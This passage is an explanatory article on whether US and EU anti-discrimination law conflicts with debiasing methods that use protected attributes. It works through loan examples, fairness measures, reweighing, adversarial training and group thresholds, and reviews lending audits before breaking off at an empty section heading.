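# Bans on using protected attributes and debiasing methods that need them

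## What the conflict is said to be

Anti-discrimination law in the United States and the European Union restricts decisions that depend on characteristics such as race and sex. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts now base many decisions on statistical models, which can give one group worse results than another even when nobody intends it. Computer scientists have developed many methods for reducing these differences, known as debiasing methods. Most of them require information about who belongs to which group, so developers who apply them work with the same characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination. Scholars disagree about whether doing so is unlawful.

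Xiang (2021) warned in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that the law could permit biased algorithms while treating corrections to them as illegal discrimination. Xiang also reported that fear of liability already discourages developers from checking their models for bias, because checking requires data on race or sex.

### The legal terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute. According to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, US credit law covers marital status and receipt of public assistance, while the law on organisations that receive federal money covers only race, colour and national origin. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute. In the United States,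 a postcode is often a proxy for race because neighbourhoods are segregated. An attribute-blind model does not receive the protected attribute as an input, though it may well receive proxies. Attribute-aware mitigation is any method that uses the protected attribute at some stage to reduce discriminatory outputs.

US and EU law both recognise discrimination by treatment and discrimination by effect. In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Its EU counterpart, direct discrimination, means treating a person less favourably on that ground. An employer who refuses to promote women discriminates in this way. Discrimination by effect does not require an intention to treat people differently. In US law, disparate impact arises when a neutral practice harms one group more and lacks sufficient justification. In EU law, indirect discrimination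 arises when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. An employer risks discriminating by effect if it demands a diploma for work that does not need one and the requirement excludes more Black than white staff.

In the United States, rules against race and sex discrimination protect everyone, including white people and men. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that white men brought many of the landmark cases to challenge policies meant to benefit minorities. A lender who adjusts a model to help women may therefore face a discrimination claim from a man.

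### Two hundred loan applicants

Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women, all with short credit histories and otherwise identical files. Twenty of the men and 10 of the women would default on a loan. The lender accepts anyone whose estimated risk is 12% or less.

An attribute-blind model cannot distinguish between these applicants, so it assigns all of them the average default rate of 15% (30 defaults in 200), and the lender rejects everyone. That estimate is 1.5 times the women's true rate of 10%, which is below the lender's limit. A model that receives the applicant's sex estimates 10% for women and 20% for men, so the lender accepts the 100 women and still rejects the 100 men.

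That one change removes an error against women. It also means that a man and a woman with the same file get different answers solely because of their sex. The man can also object that he would probably have repaid the loan, as 80 of the 100 men would. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, define the rule at issue formally. They divide what the lender knows about a person, x, into a protected part and an unprotected part, x<sub>u</sub>. A decision rule d satisfies "anti-classification" if d(x) = d(x′) for any two people with x<sub>u</sub> = x′<sub>u</sub>. Of the two models, only the blind one meets this condition.

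Who gains from adding sex depends on where the lender sets the limit. At 16%, the blind lender would accept all 200 applicants, and adding sex would only take loans away from men. At 25%, adding sex would change nothing.

The example also shows why people argue about how to measure fairness. Four measures matter in what follows:

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision.
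- The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a reference group. The US agency for equal employment uses four-fifths as a guideline in hiring, though not as a strict rule.
- Error rates by group count wrong decisions of a given kind within each group, here the rejection of people who would have repaid and the acceptance of people who default.
- Calibration means that people with an estimated risk of 10% turn out to default 10% of the time, and the check has to hold within each group. The idea is an old standard in educational and psychological testing, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, noted.

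| | Blind model | Model that receives sex |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, women / men | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Adverse impact ratio, men to women | undefined | 0 |
| Rejections among women who would repay | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Rejections among men who would repay | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Acceptances among women who would default | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acceptances among men who would default | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
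| Estimated / actual default rate, women | 15% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Estimated / actual default rate, men | 15% / 20% | 20% / 20% |

The blind model has equal selection rates and error rates for both sexes because it gives nobody a loan. Its 15% estimate is exactly right across all 200 people but miscalibrated for each sex, and nobody would notice this without separating the results by sex. The other model is well calibrated but very unequal by every other measure in the table.

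Xiang recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect model cannot satisfy both sides when the underlying rates differ between groups. If its labels mean the same thing for each group, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups. A developer who wants to debias a model therefore has to choose a measure of fairness first.

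None of the measures is enough to establish discrimination or rule it out. A low adverse impact ratio in lending may reflect only a difference in creditworthiness. For calibration, Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores could be calibrated for each racial group, yet the bank could still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

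Real lenders face a version of the 200-applicant problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform whose model excluded race and gender. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues found that the model's risk estimates were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Including race and gender corrected both errors, but in their view a lender who included them would violate US fair lending law. The correction would also raise the estimated risk of Black borrowers, so using a protected attribute does not always favour the group that most needs the law's protection.

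### Why some prefer blindness and others awareness

People who favour blindness can point to the rejected man, who has the same file as a woman who got a loan but was judged by an average over other men. They can also argue from privacy, since a company that never records religion or ethnic origin cannot leak it or act on it directly. They also fear misuse, because someone with bad intentions could use racial data to find the closest proxies for a group and build a model that shuts the group out. As Xiang explains, the US Supreme Court tightened its review of racial classifications by government largely because it doubted that judges could tell benign ones from harmful ones. Under a flat prohibition, judges don't have to guess at motives.

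The women whom the blind lender turned away are an argument for awareness. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar example from criminal justice. A woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence than a man with much the same criminal record, so a gender-neutral score overstates her risk and can lead to a harsher decision. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason. Daniel Ho, a law professor interviewed by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, makes the more general point that a developer can hardly be fair without knowing how a model affects different groups.

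Legal scholars had this disagreement long before machine learning. Their debate was between anti-classification, the principle that the law should stop people from sorting others by race or sex, and anti-subordination, the principle that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups even if that requires some unequal treatment.

### The argument in three premises

The claim that anti-discrimination law and debiasing conflict rests on three premises:

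1. The law forbids the use of protected attributes.
2. Effective debiasing uses protected attributes.
3. "Use" means the same thing in both premises.

If all three hold, the law forbids effective debiasing.

The premise about the law has considerable support, but it is too broad. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argue that US constitutional law has turned sharply towards anti-classification, and that this is a basic challenge to a field whose methods overwhelmingly rely on classifying people by protected attributes. In Kim's (2022) account, in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, the law restricts particular ways of acting on race. Kim observes that US employers and public bodies routinely collect demographic information without legal trouble, and that courts have allowed employers to take steps to attract a more diverse pool of applicants.

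The premise about debiasing is better supported. Kim reports a consensus among researchers that blinding a model does not prevent discriminatory effects. One reason is that models can rely on proxies for the protected attribute. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that did not receive applicants' sex after finding that it had learned from past hiring to mark down graduates of women's colleges. In the loan example, which has no proxies, blinding fails because the model lacks a fact that would make its estimates accurate. Some debiasing methods use proxies instead of the protected attribute. Xiang judges these less effective and notes that a correction based on postcodes, for example, may help minority applicants in mostly minority areas but make results worse for those who live elsewhere.

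In most cases, whether there is a conflict depends on the third premise, that "use" has a single meaning. An auditor who sorts last year's loans by sex to look for errors uses a protected attribute, and so does a lender who rejects a man because he is a man. If the law forbids only the lender's use, and the debiasing method needs only the auditor's, there is no conflict. A conflict remains if the method must apply the attribute to individual applicants, as in the loan example.

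### Six stages of use

Since so much depends on the point at which the attribute enters, it helps to separate six stages.

| Stage of use | How the attribute enters | With the 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Collection or inference | Someone records the attribute or estimates it from other data | The lender asks for sex on the form, or guesses it from first names |
| Measurement | Someone compares a model's results across groups | An auditor finds that the 15% estimate is too high for women |
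| Choice among finished models | A developer builds several blind models, compares their results by group and picks one | The lender adopts the blind model that overstates women's risk least |
| Training | The attribute shapes the model, which does not receive it afterwards | The developer uses sex to adjust the model, then leaves it out of the inputs |
| Decision | The model or the lender applies the attribute to the individual applicant | Women get an estimate of 10% and men 20% |
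| Internal representation | The model derives the attribute from other inputs, and a developer finds or alters the resulting pattern inside it | A language model encodes sex from the wording of application letters, and the developer erases that signal |

Legal risk does not rise evenly down the table. In Europe, collection can be the hardest step because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts the processing of "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, health and religion, though not sex or age. Discrimination law still applies when an attribute is guessed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that froze a man's account because it had classified him as a woman, and treats this as sex discrimination even though the guess was wrong.

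Kim regards audits and the repair of faulty training data as lawful in the United States, and the use of race to secure fixed proportions among those accepted as probably unlawful. The legality of methods that use race only in training is less certain. Kim also argues that some uses of race when making decisions should be lawful, for instance where unstable housing predicts reoffending for one group but not for another. This reasoning rests partly on the fact that developers can build many equally good models for the same task, so a person rejected by one model had no prior claim to be judged by any of the others.

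Other scholars give the stage much less weight. Kim criticises Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) for treating the various methods as one generic "race-aware model" and concluding that any such model is discriminatory unless the developer can justify it as affirmative action, the US term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group.

The US government took a similarly broad view in April 2026, when the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, the department argued that a duty to monitor and correct statistical disparities in effect forces developers to calibrate their models by race, sex and religion. By that argument, even measuring disparities becomes suspect once the law requires someone to act on the result. The Attorneys General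 of Massachusetts and 13 other states, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), hold that liability for unjustified disparate impacts is constitutional, and they recommend that organisations collect data to make sure their practices are fair.

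## How debiasing methods use protected attributes

Some debiasing methods need protected attributes only while a developer builds the model, but others need them for every applicant for as long as the model is in use. The table lists the main methods for predictive models.

| Method | Where it uses the attribute | Does the finished system need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the attribute from the inputs | Nowhere, except to check the result | No |
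| Adjusting proxies | Training | No |
| Reweighing the training data | Training | No |
| Training with a fairness penalty | Training | No |
| Adversarial training | Training, to change the internal representation | No |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Decision | Yes |
| Debiasing through non-protected attributes | Nowhere, except to check the result | No |

Developers can also choose among many trained models that don't take the protected attribute as an input, train a model with the attribute and then average its predictions over the attribute's possible values, or edit a language model's activations.

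### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, found that deleting the protected attribute from the data does not always remove discrimination from the decisions. They call this the redlining effect, after the old US practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. The remaining columns often contain much the same information. For example, researchers test methods on Adult, a set of US census records, by predicting who earns more than $50,000. One column gives family relationship, and Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, found that the entries "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex.

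Features can also act as proxies in combination. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained models to predict the protected attribute from all the other features together. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.694 for race in the COMPAS data, 0.935 for sex in Adult and 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays. A model that reads those X-rays can therefore infer a patient's sex almost perfectly without being told it.

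Strong proxies cause the most harm when the training labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the high-income women in the Adult dataset as low earners, then trained a blind model on the result. The model's rate of correctly identifying high earners was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men before the relabelling and 21 points lower after it. In the COMPAS dataset, where the other features reveal less about race, the same kind of relabelling made no significant difference.

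In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) measured how much disparity remains after neutralising protected attributes. Barach trained a model on the Adult dataset as a stand-in for software that screens job applicants, with a high income counting as "advance to the next round". The model received sex, race and age group as well as education, weekly hours and type of employer. Women advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men. Barach then set the three protected attributes to a common baseline for every candidate, flagged each decision that changed, and replaced it with the new outcome. This raised the ratio for sex to 0.449, still well short of the four-fifths guideline of 0.80, and the ratio for race from 0.386 to 0.582.

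Barach blames the remaining gap on proxy leakage, meaning that features the audit treated as merit, such as education and hours worked, are correlated with sex and race. The gap is good evidence that neutralising an attribute leaves a disparity behind, but it does not isolate the effect of deletion, because the model had the attributes during training. A model trained without them might have relied more heavily on the proxies. The improvement would also come with a drop in the overall acceptance rate, from 12.8% to about 6.6%. The audit flagged 8.0% of all decisions, and rejections that turned into acceptances made up only 0.9% of all decisions, so the other 7.1% must have been acceptances that turned into rejections.

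A developer could delete the proxies too. Kamiran and Calders used this as their baseline method, removing the attribute along with the features most correlated with it. But many proxies are also useful predictors. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps predict both their age and their reliability as a borrower.

Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes adjusting such features instead. A test first flags a feature if, among people with some value or range of it, the share who belong to one group is at least T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ). Here π is the group's share of the population and B is how many times more common the value must be among members than among everyone else. For a group that makes up 20% of the population and B = 19, the threshold is 83%. A second model then learns a correction to the flagged feature from each person's other features. It needs the protected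 attribute during training but not afterwards. In Californian census data, deleting education lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887. At three settings that reduced the feature's concentration in one group, one version of the adjusted feature preserved between 51% and 89% of the AUC that deletion would have lost. However, the method adjusts features one at a time. It relies on the other features jointly revealing group membership, and the lender's model can use the same combination.

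### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing changes how much each training example counts and leaves the labels alone. Kamiran and Calders developed it for cases such as an employment bureau whose records reflect years of favouritism towards white men. Each example from group a with label y receives the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of examples that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Combinations rarer than expected get a weight above 1, and those more common than expected get a weight below 1.

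Suppose the records cover 100 male and 100 female applicants, and past managers accepted 60 of the men and 30 of the women. Half of the applicants are men and 45% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted men would make up 22.5% of the data if acceptance were independent of sex. They make up 30%, so their weight is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75. Accepted women would also make up 22.5%, but they make up 15%, so their weight is 0.225 / 0.15 = 1.5.

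| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted men | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Rejected men | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Accepted women | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Rejected women | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

In the weighted data, both sexes have an acceptance rate of 45%. During training, a mistake about an accepted woman counts twice as much as a mistake about an accepted man. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) points out that with two groups and two labels, the developer needs only these four weights. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on debiasing methods, describes reweighing as suitable for any model that accepts weights. For models that do not, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some examples and drop others, which has a similar effect. The developer can delete the column for sex after calculating the weights.

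The weights shift both groups towards each other, which can do harm. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the method on 3,000 simulated datasets in which a model had to detect a relatively rare event, such as an illness. In one set-up, a minority group had the higher rate of illness, 13.5% against 10%. Reweighing narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or roughly 82 more missed patients per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

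The labels in these simulations were correct, but when real labels are wrong, the same weights can repair the error. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may under-record among minority women because they screen and treat these women less often. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that a related form of reweighing can recover the right decision rule from labels that wrongly mark some members of one group as negative. The proof assumes that the two groups have the same true rate of positive cases and that the bias and noise in the labels stay within certain limits. A developer who wants to use reweighing therefore needs to know both who belongs to which group and why the groups' recorded rates differ.

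### Training with a penalty or an adversary

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error. Training under a fairness constraint changes the goal to

average error + λ × (gap between groups)

The gap can be a difference in selection rates, error rates or another measure the developer chooses. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to narrow the gap, and at λ = 0 the model trains as usual. Some versions cap the gap at a fixed level instead of penalising it.

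Selection rates are hard to use in training because they change only when someone crosses the line between rejection and acceptance. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, explain that developers therefore penalize a smoother quantity instead, such as the correlation between the attribute and the model's score. The algorithm needs the attribute throughout training to calculate this penalty, but the finished model does not take the attribute as an input.

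No value of λ would help with the 200 loan applicants who have identical files, because a blind model cannot distinguish between them. Methods that use the attribute only in training can treat groups differently afterwards only if the permitted features contain some information about group membership.

Adversarial training aims to remove information about the protected attribute from a model's internal representation of each person. The developer trains two models together. The first predicts the outcome, and the second, called the adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the first model's representation. Training penalizes the first model whenever the adversary predicts well, so the first model learns to predict the outcome using representations that reveal less about the attribute. After training, the developer discards the adversary.

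Hiding the group is difficult and not always desirable. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training and other methods with the same aim on chest X-rays, and also applied one of the others to five tabular datasets. To widen the difference between the groups' underlying rates, they removed some positive cases from the group that had fewer. No method erased the group information completely. The method that came closest gave nearly equal selection rates, but it widened the gap in error rates in four of seven tests, including an increase from 0.28 to 0.40 in Adult. The gap narrowed for COMPAS and for both X-ray tasks.

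There is a mathematical reason for the trade-off. If π₀ and π₁ are the true rates of positive cases in two groups, any model with equal selection rates has error rates e₀ and e₁ that satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If the true rates in two groups are 60% and 30%, the groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points, and all of this error may fall on one group. Parikh and colleagues had better results when they hid group membership only among people with the same outcome, such as among high earners and, separately, among low earners. In the Adult dataset, this reduced the error-rate gap to 0.08 with much less loss of accuracy, although calibration within groups got worse.

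### Different thresholds for different groups

In 2016 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed a method that leaves the trained model as it is and changes how the decision maker uses its scores. A lender might reject men with an estimated default risk above 12% and women with one above 14%. The developer sets the thresholds to equalize a chosen measure across groups, such as the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan.

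This method works with any model that produces scores, including one that the lender has bought and cannot retrain. It also preserves the ranking of applicants within each group. But the lender has to know each applicant's sex, and a man and a woman with the same score of 13% get different answers. Anti-classification rules out this method more plainly than any other here.

### What happens when the model sees the attribute only in training

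Lipton and colleagues compared using a different decision threshold for each group with "disparate learning processes", methods that use the protected attribute in training but produce a model that doesn't use it to make decisions. Lipton and colleagues argue that these methods bring back unequal treatment through proxies, even though they seem to avoid the legal problem by always giving two people with the same permitted features the same decision.

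The clearest case is when the permitted features x exactly determine the attribute z, so that z = g(x) for some function g. Any rule f(x, z) that uses the attribute can then be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which makes identical decisions without taking z as an input. A sufficiently flexible training method would find that rule. Lipton and colleagues believe the rewritten rule should be no less legally suspect than the original.

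Features usually reveal the attribute only in part, so the method also makes mistakes about individuals. Lipton and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and the men averaged 11 years of it and the women 5. The data also included hair length, and the women tended to have longer hair. An unconstrained model hired women at 26% of the men's rate and agreed with past decisions 96% of the time. A constrained model made the rates nearly equal by favouring long hair, but its agreement with past decisions fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men with much less.

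The effect seen with hair length in the hiring model also appeared in more realistic data, the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The constrained model changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of 5 women whose files resembled the men's, while men whose files resembled the women's gained places.

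Group thresholds avoid this reshuffling. The theorem of Lipton and colleagues concerns the most accurate rule that keeps the difference or ratio between selection rates within a given limit. That rule accepts a person when

P(Y = 1 | x, z) ≥ t_z

where the left side is the probability of a good outcome given everything known about the person, including the group, and t_z is the group's own threshold. A blind rule with the same selection rates can match its accuracy only if it makes the same decisions. The reason is simple once the number of places for each group is fixed. The most accurate choice is to fill each group's places with its most promising members. A blind rule that favours long hair fills some of the women's places with less promising women.

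In the admissions data, the unconstrained model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The constrained model could raise this to 77.6% at most. Group thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to close to 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On census income data, the constrained model lowered the women's relative rate from 31% to 29%, whereas thresholds raised it to 52.9% at the same accuracy. Some of that difference is due to the particular constrained method, which relies on an approximation.

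The theorem assumes that the decision maker knows the true probabilities, which in practice requires enough good data on each group. It also assumes that the probabilities are spread out, so that no large set of people is tied at the threshold. It defines fairness as a limit on differences in selection rates, and Lipton and colleagues state that their results do not directly carry over to measures such as equality of opportunity, which requires that creditworthy members of each group have the same chance of a loan. It defines accuracy as agreement with the labels, so where past decision makers discriminated, the rule that counts as more accurate may be the one that copies their decisions more closely.

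Within these limits, the result makes it harder to defend a sharp distinction between using an attribute in training and using it in decisions. With training-stage methods, a lender doesn't have to ask applicants their sex, but applicants benefit according to how typical of their sex they appear. Developers also have a reason to add features that predict group membership but are irrelevant to the job or loan. Thresholds are easier to inspect, and a developer can set them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses out.

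### Debiasing without the protected attribute

Some methods are intended to reduce bias in predictive models without using the protected attribute. In adversarially reweighted learning, the algorithm searches for regions of the data where the model makes many errors and gives them more weight, because they may contain the disadvantaged groups. Another method, learning from failure, trains one network to exaggerate its biases and a second to concentrate on the examples that run against those biases.

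*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses other attributes in place of protected ones. Its models detect visible traits in photographs of faces. The developer trains an ordinary model to detect one trait, such as a big nose, then looks for the other labelled trait across which the model's accuracy varies most. The developer then retrains the model to separate every combination of the two traits, and can add a third trait that is statistically independent of the second.

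In one test, the original model detected big noses with 77.4% accuracy. It was 2.7 percentage points more accurate for men than for women, and 10.8 points less accurate for young people than for older ones. The method narrowed these gaps to 1.1 and 5.2 points. Training the same way with the real gender or age labels narrowed them to 0.7 and 3.9 points.

A substitute trait often works because it is a proxy for the protected attribute. When Majumdar and colleagues debiased a sideburns detector, they selected a trait that had a correlation of 0.79 with gender. Adding another trait with a correlation of only 0.02 made the gender gap slightly wider again. But correlation doesn't explain everything, because for grey hair, a trait with a correlation of 0.11 did almost as well as gender itself. Part of the gain may come from better training in general, since the original models were sometimes so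 poor that, for example, a fringe detector predicted that nobody had a fringe.

Majumdar and colleagues still used gender and age labels to evaluate their models. They needed those labels to report that the gaps had narrowed and to find that the additional trait helped in some cases and hurt in others. A method that avoids the attribute in training therefore still needs it for evaluation.

An estimate of a protected attribute is only a partial substitute for the true attribute. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model can be fair with respect to a guessed attribute and unfair with respect to the true one. Suppose an auditor guesses the sex of 200 applicants, labels 100 as women and 100 as men, and is correct for 60 in each set. The lender accepts 50 people from each set, so the acceptance rates look equal. But the accepted applicants could be 40 women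 and 10 men from the first set, and 30 women and 20 men from the second. The lender would then have accepted 70 of the 100 women and only 30 of the 100 men. To rule this out, the auditor needs reliable information about the sex of at least some applicants.

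## Evidence from lending, medicine and other prediction models

Researchers have used loan records and patient data to test the effects of giving models protected attributes. In the lending studies, this helped women and hurt Black borrowers. In medicine, including race made some predictions much more accurate for Black patients, but using it in an equation could also delay their care.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

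US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for personal loans about their race, so auditors have to rely on estimates. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, the lending platform estimated race from surname and address, using a method called BISG, and gender from first names. The researchers studied 79,251 three-year loans that the platform made in 2019. Software alone decided whom to accept and what to charge. The platform shared every variable its model used, which outside auditors rarely see, but withheld the model's risk scores.

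The main test compares profits. It goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who reasoned that if a lender estimates risk accurately and charges accordingly, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If loans to one group earn more, the lender has probably overcharged its members for the risk they pose. Coots and colleagues pooled each group's payments and calculated the annualised internal rate of return, the rate r that solves

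amount lent = Σ (repayment in month t) / (1 + r)<sup>t/12</sup>

A lender who lends $1,000 and gets back $1,083 a year later, for example, has a return of 8.3%.

| Group | Annual return | Default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| White borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Hispanic borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
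| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest rate. Black borrowers paid 0.8 percentage points more than white borrowers, which was not enough to offset their higher default rate. The platform's prices therefore favoured men and Black borrowers by the profit test.

Default rates alone would be a poor test of whether a lender applies the same standard to different groups. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk exactly and accepts anyone at 10% or below. If most accepted people in one group have a risk of 3% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same limit to both. Statisticians call this problem inframarginality. Comparing profits avoids this problem, because riskier borrowers should be paying more.

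The profit test itself assumes that lenders compete and that they don't demand extra profit for taking on risk. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues wrote in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, an earlier version of the paper, that their argument "rests critically" on this indifference to risk. The platform didn't meet this assumption, because it aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. But its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to them. Caution about risk should therefore have made these loans slightly more profitable than the others, but they were less profitable.

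Another possibility is that men and Black borrowers shop around more and accept only cheap offers. To check this, the researchers estimated the returns on a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for. The gaps remained, but this check is weaker than the main result because it relies on predicted returns for loans that many applicants never took.

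A lender might also charge some people more because they are willing to pay more. Coots and colleagues do not treat this as a legitimate reason, because US courts have recognised only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal loan terms.

### What changed when the lending model received race and gender

To find the cause of the gaps, Coots and colleagues trained two models on the platform's variables. One was blind, meaning it did not use race or gender, and the other also received the estimates of both. The blind model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women, but was about right for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Consistent with this, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers charged the same interest rate by the platform, and women defaulted less often than men charged the same rate.

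The aware model corrected both errors but ranked borrowers by risk barely better than the blind model did (AUC 0.667 against 0.665). Switching to the aware model would have a larger effect on borrowers than on ranking accuracy.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 points | about none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black borrowers | −3 points | +0.8 points |
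| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | +1 point | about none |

Coots and colleagues define discriminatory pricing as a price difference between groups that creditworthiness does not explain. By that definition, the race-aware model discriminates less. But it would widen the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and the other groups by about 4 percentage points, and it would charge some people more because of their estimated race.

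The audit is good evidence that blind models can misjudge whole groups, but weaker evidence of what race itself contributes. The aware model received BISG probabilities, which depend partly on address, so some of the improvement may come from information about neighbourhoods. The researchers also used these probabilities to check calibration, and they note that such estimates can understate racial disparities, in which case the true gaps would be wider.

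The profit test also covers only loan pricing, so a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, charge the rest fairly and still pass. The data come from one platform, although the researchers cite other studies in which credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's.

Lenders may be able to correct the errors without using race or gender. The permitted variables may leave out something that affects repayment, such as whether a borrower has relatives who can help in a bad month. A lender who could measure it might be able to calibrate a blind model. But Coots and colleagues point out that nobody knows which variables would close the gap or how practical it would be to collect them.

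### One set of borrowers under three legal regimes

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, asked how the same borrowers would fare under different laws. They trained models on the records of more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international lender, and simulated three legal regimes. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, describes the regimes as follows, with the researchers' own examples of countries.

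| Regime | May the lender collect gender? | May the model use it as an input? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Singapore |
| 2 | Yes | No | EU countries, Canada |
| 3 | No | No | United States |

The researchers measured discrimination as the gap between women and men in positive predictive value, the share of accepted applicants who repay. If accepted women repay more often than accepted men, the lender has probably set women a stricter standard. Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that withholding gender from the models multiplied this gap by nearly 2.8 and reduced profits by about 0.25%. According to the Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, using gender in one simulation lowered women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

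Ovchinnikov explains the effect with an example about work experience. Suppose women with three years of experience repay as reliably as men with five, while men with three years are too risky. A model that doesn't use gender gives everyone with three years the same estimate. Men make up about 80% of past borrowers worldwide, so that estimate mostly reflects how men repay, and the lender rejects the women too. Kelley says in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley* that women in this setting are more creditworthy than men but fewer in number.

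Leaving gender out of the data causes problems beyond the loss of that variable. Kelley and colleagues found that it also changed which features the training procedure built and kept. Even so, the machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models such as logistic regression.

The researchers also tested methods for lenders who may collect applicants' gender but may not use it as a model input. A lender can remove some men from the training data or add copies of women's records. Women's records then have more influence on the model's prediction for applicants with three years of experience, so the lender accepts all of them, including the riskier men. This reduces both discrimination and profit. A lender can also use gender to choose the model's general settings and then train the model without it, which had a similar effect on discrimination with little loss of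 profit.

A lender barred from collecting gender in one country could train a model to predict it using data from another country where collection is legal. In the simulation, such a model predicted gender correctly up to 91% of the time. Using the predictions reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profits by 0.15%. A ban on collection therefore does little to stop a determined lender from using gender, though the lender may face the same legal objections as if it had asked applicants for their gender.

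The factor of 2.8 needs some caution because positive predictive value can differ between groups even when a lender estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies one limit. Coots and colleagues identified the same weakness in default rates. A small gap can also nearly triple and still be small. The fall in women's rejection rate is easier to interpret and is consistent with other evidence. In the audit of 79,251 loans, women would also have gained from a model that used gender. USAID (2024) found that training separate credit models for women and men expanded women's access to credit without raising default rates.

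### Hiding race from human lenders

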